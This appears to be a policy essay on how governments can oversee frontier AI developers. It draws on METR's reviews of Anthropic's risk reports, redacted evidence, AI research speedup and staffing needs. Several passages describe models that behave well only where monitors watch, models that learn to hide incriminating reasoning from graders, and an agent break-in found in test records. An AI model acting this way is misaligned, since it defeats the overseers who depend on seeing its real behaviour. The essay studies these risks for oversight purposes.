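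METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outsiders study a developer's internal incidents and check whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behavior. For example, if a company trains a model until it stops misbehaving where monitors can see it, the model may have learned to behave only in those situations. Government testers who receive only a model can't do this kind of analysis, because the company has most of the records.

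### Evidence that companies withhold

Officials who rely on a company's records see only those it chooses to share. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), conducted for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers examined the internal version of the August report.

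Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This conclusion should give a government limited comfort, because it becomes weaker each time the company trains a more capable model.

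The internal version of Anthropic's report contained examples that the company had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public version would therefore have had too favorable a view of the monitoring. METR's review was fairly brief and used only the company's report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

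The two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Publicly, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though it called a figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate as an estimate but left out how close to two the company thought the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

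Anthropic published some embarrassing facts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against helping people build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned of this four months later, in August. The same report described mistakes in how Anthropic had trained its models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company did not have to reveal these mistakes, and that readers have to presume it did not leave out something worse.

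Reviewers who see the withheld evidence can at least say whether it matters. For its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

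An outside request can also lead a company to find something it missed. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its agents covered about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had overlooked. These contained evidence of a fourth break-in, which the company had held since January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

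METR still had to negotiate its access with the companies. In its pilot assessment, each of the four companies could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR disclosed a removal only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgments. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

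A government office with a legal right to the full records could make those comparisons without a company's goodwill. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department unredacted versions of companies' reports, but a company could still leave something out when writing the report. Officials would therefore also need to see some of the underlying records, and to choose which ones themselves rather than let the company choose.

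### Training methods and AI's share of the research

Outsiders know little about how companies train their best models, because the methods are valuable trade secrets. One sign of this is how widely estimates vary of the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold, though secrecy doesn't explain the whole range, because researchers also measure the fall in different ways. This uncertainty is a serious problem for laws that apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. After two years at the low rate, a developer could match a model trained at that limit with a ninth of the computing power. At the high rate, it would need only one 3,600th, and the limit would be almost useless for spotting dangerous models.

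Training methods also affect how far officials can trust a test. Testers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is planning something harmful. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed this reasoning to grading quite a lot during training. A model that gets better grades when its reasoning looks good may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Testers who receive only the finished model can't tell whether its reasoning was graded, but they could ask the company, which could answer without revealing anything that would help a competitor.

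Companies increasingly use AI to develop the next model. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's statement that its staff each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80 percent of it. Code output is a poor measure of progress because researchers still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for the results. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR's estimate of the speedup in the company's overall progress was far lower.

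From August 12 to October 29, METR received scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. According to Brinsa, most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The team attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI, but this estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

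METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models in this assessment. The assessment is still officials' best independent estimate so far of how fast a frontier company is advancing, but it covers only one. If other companies have sped up by a similar amount, a testing process designed for the pace of 2025 will fall behind.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained in October that the company's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when methods change every few months, but a law like SB 53, which makes a company follow its own framework, can do little about internal use if the framework contains no specific commitments on it.

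METR obtained the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With those dates, an agency could measure the gap between internal use and release instead of relying on outside estimates that put it at two months. Reporting the dates to the government in confidence would reveal very little about a company's methods.

### Too few people to interpret the reports

More disclosure will help only if officials can interpret what they receive. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August report is more than 60 pages long. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence on research speed had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Both groups are specialists with extensive access, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' summaries of internal risks, mainly prepares for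 disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires.

Analyzing the companies' reports would not take many people. If the five companies with CAISI testing agreements each sent a monthly report, officials would receive 60 a year. If two specialists each spent two weeks on every report, that would take 240 weeks of work, or about five people working full-time. CAISI could afford five people even on its $15 million budget, but it would be competing for them with the companies whose reports they would read. If the NSA, the Treasury and CAISI each analyzed the reports separately, the government would need about fifteen people.

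Sharing evaluation software and testing would help governments. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Britain and the United States have already tested a Chinese model together. Agencies could also require every company to report in the same format, so that analysts could compare companies without working out what each one had measured.

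Outside experts could find some mistakes that a small government staff misses, but only if they can see the work. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" because the White House keeps its framework and evaluations private.

### Who knows what, and when

The table below follows a typical new, closed American model in 2026 from the end of its training. The public eventually gets similar abilities in models that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Unreleased models are two months further ahead, so the total delay from first use inside a company is about six months. With CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by eight months, the total would be about ten.

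| | What they can know | When they usually learn it | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's staff | Test results, training methods, internal use and the incidents they have found | During training or soon after | Abilities nobody has tested for and incidents nobody has noticed |
| Government testers | Their own results, plus what the company tells them | Usually in the last weeks before release; earlier only if the company agrees | Most training methods, and models that companies keep to themselves |
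| Elected officials | Agency and company briefings, some of them classified, and published reports | After the testers or the company, and sometimes only after an incident | Whether a briefing left out something important |
| Allies | Britain's own tests of some models; for most others, published reports and the released model | Before release for Britain, if Washington and the company allow it; otherwise at release or later | Most unreleased models, and the results of classified American tests |
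| The public | System cards, redacted risk reports and released models with safeguards on | About two months after staff for a typical model; some models never come out | Redacted evidence, the government's benchmark and most of its test results |
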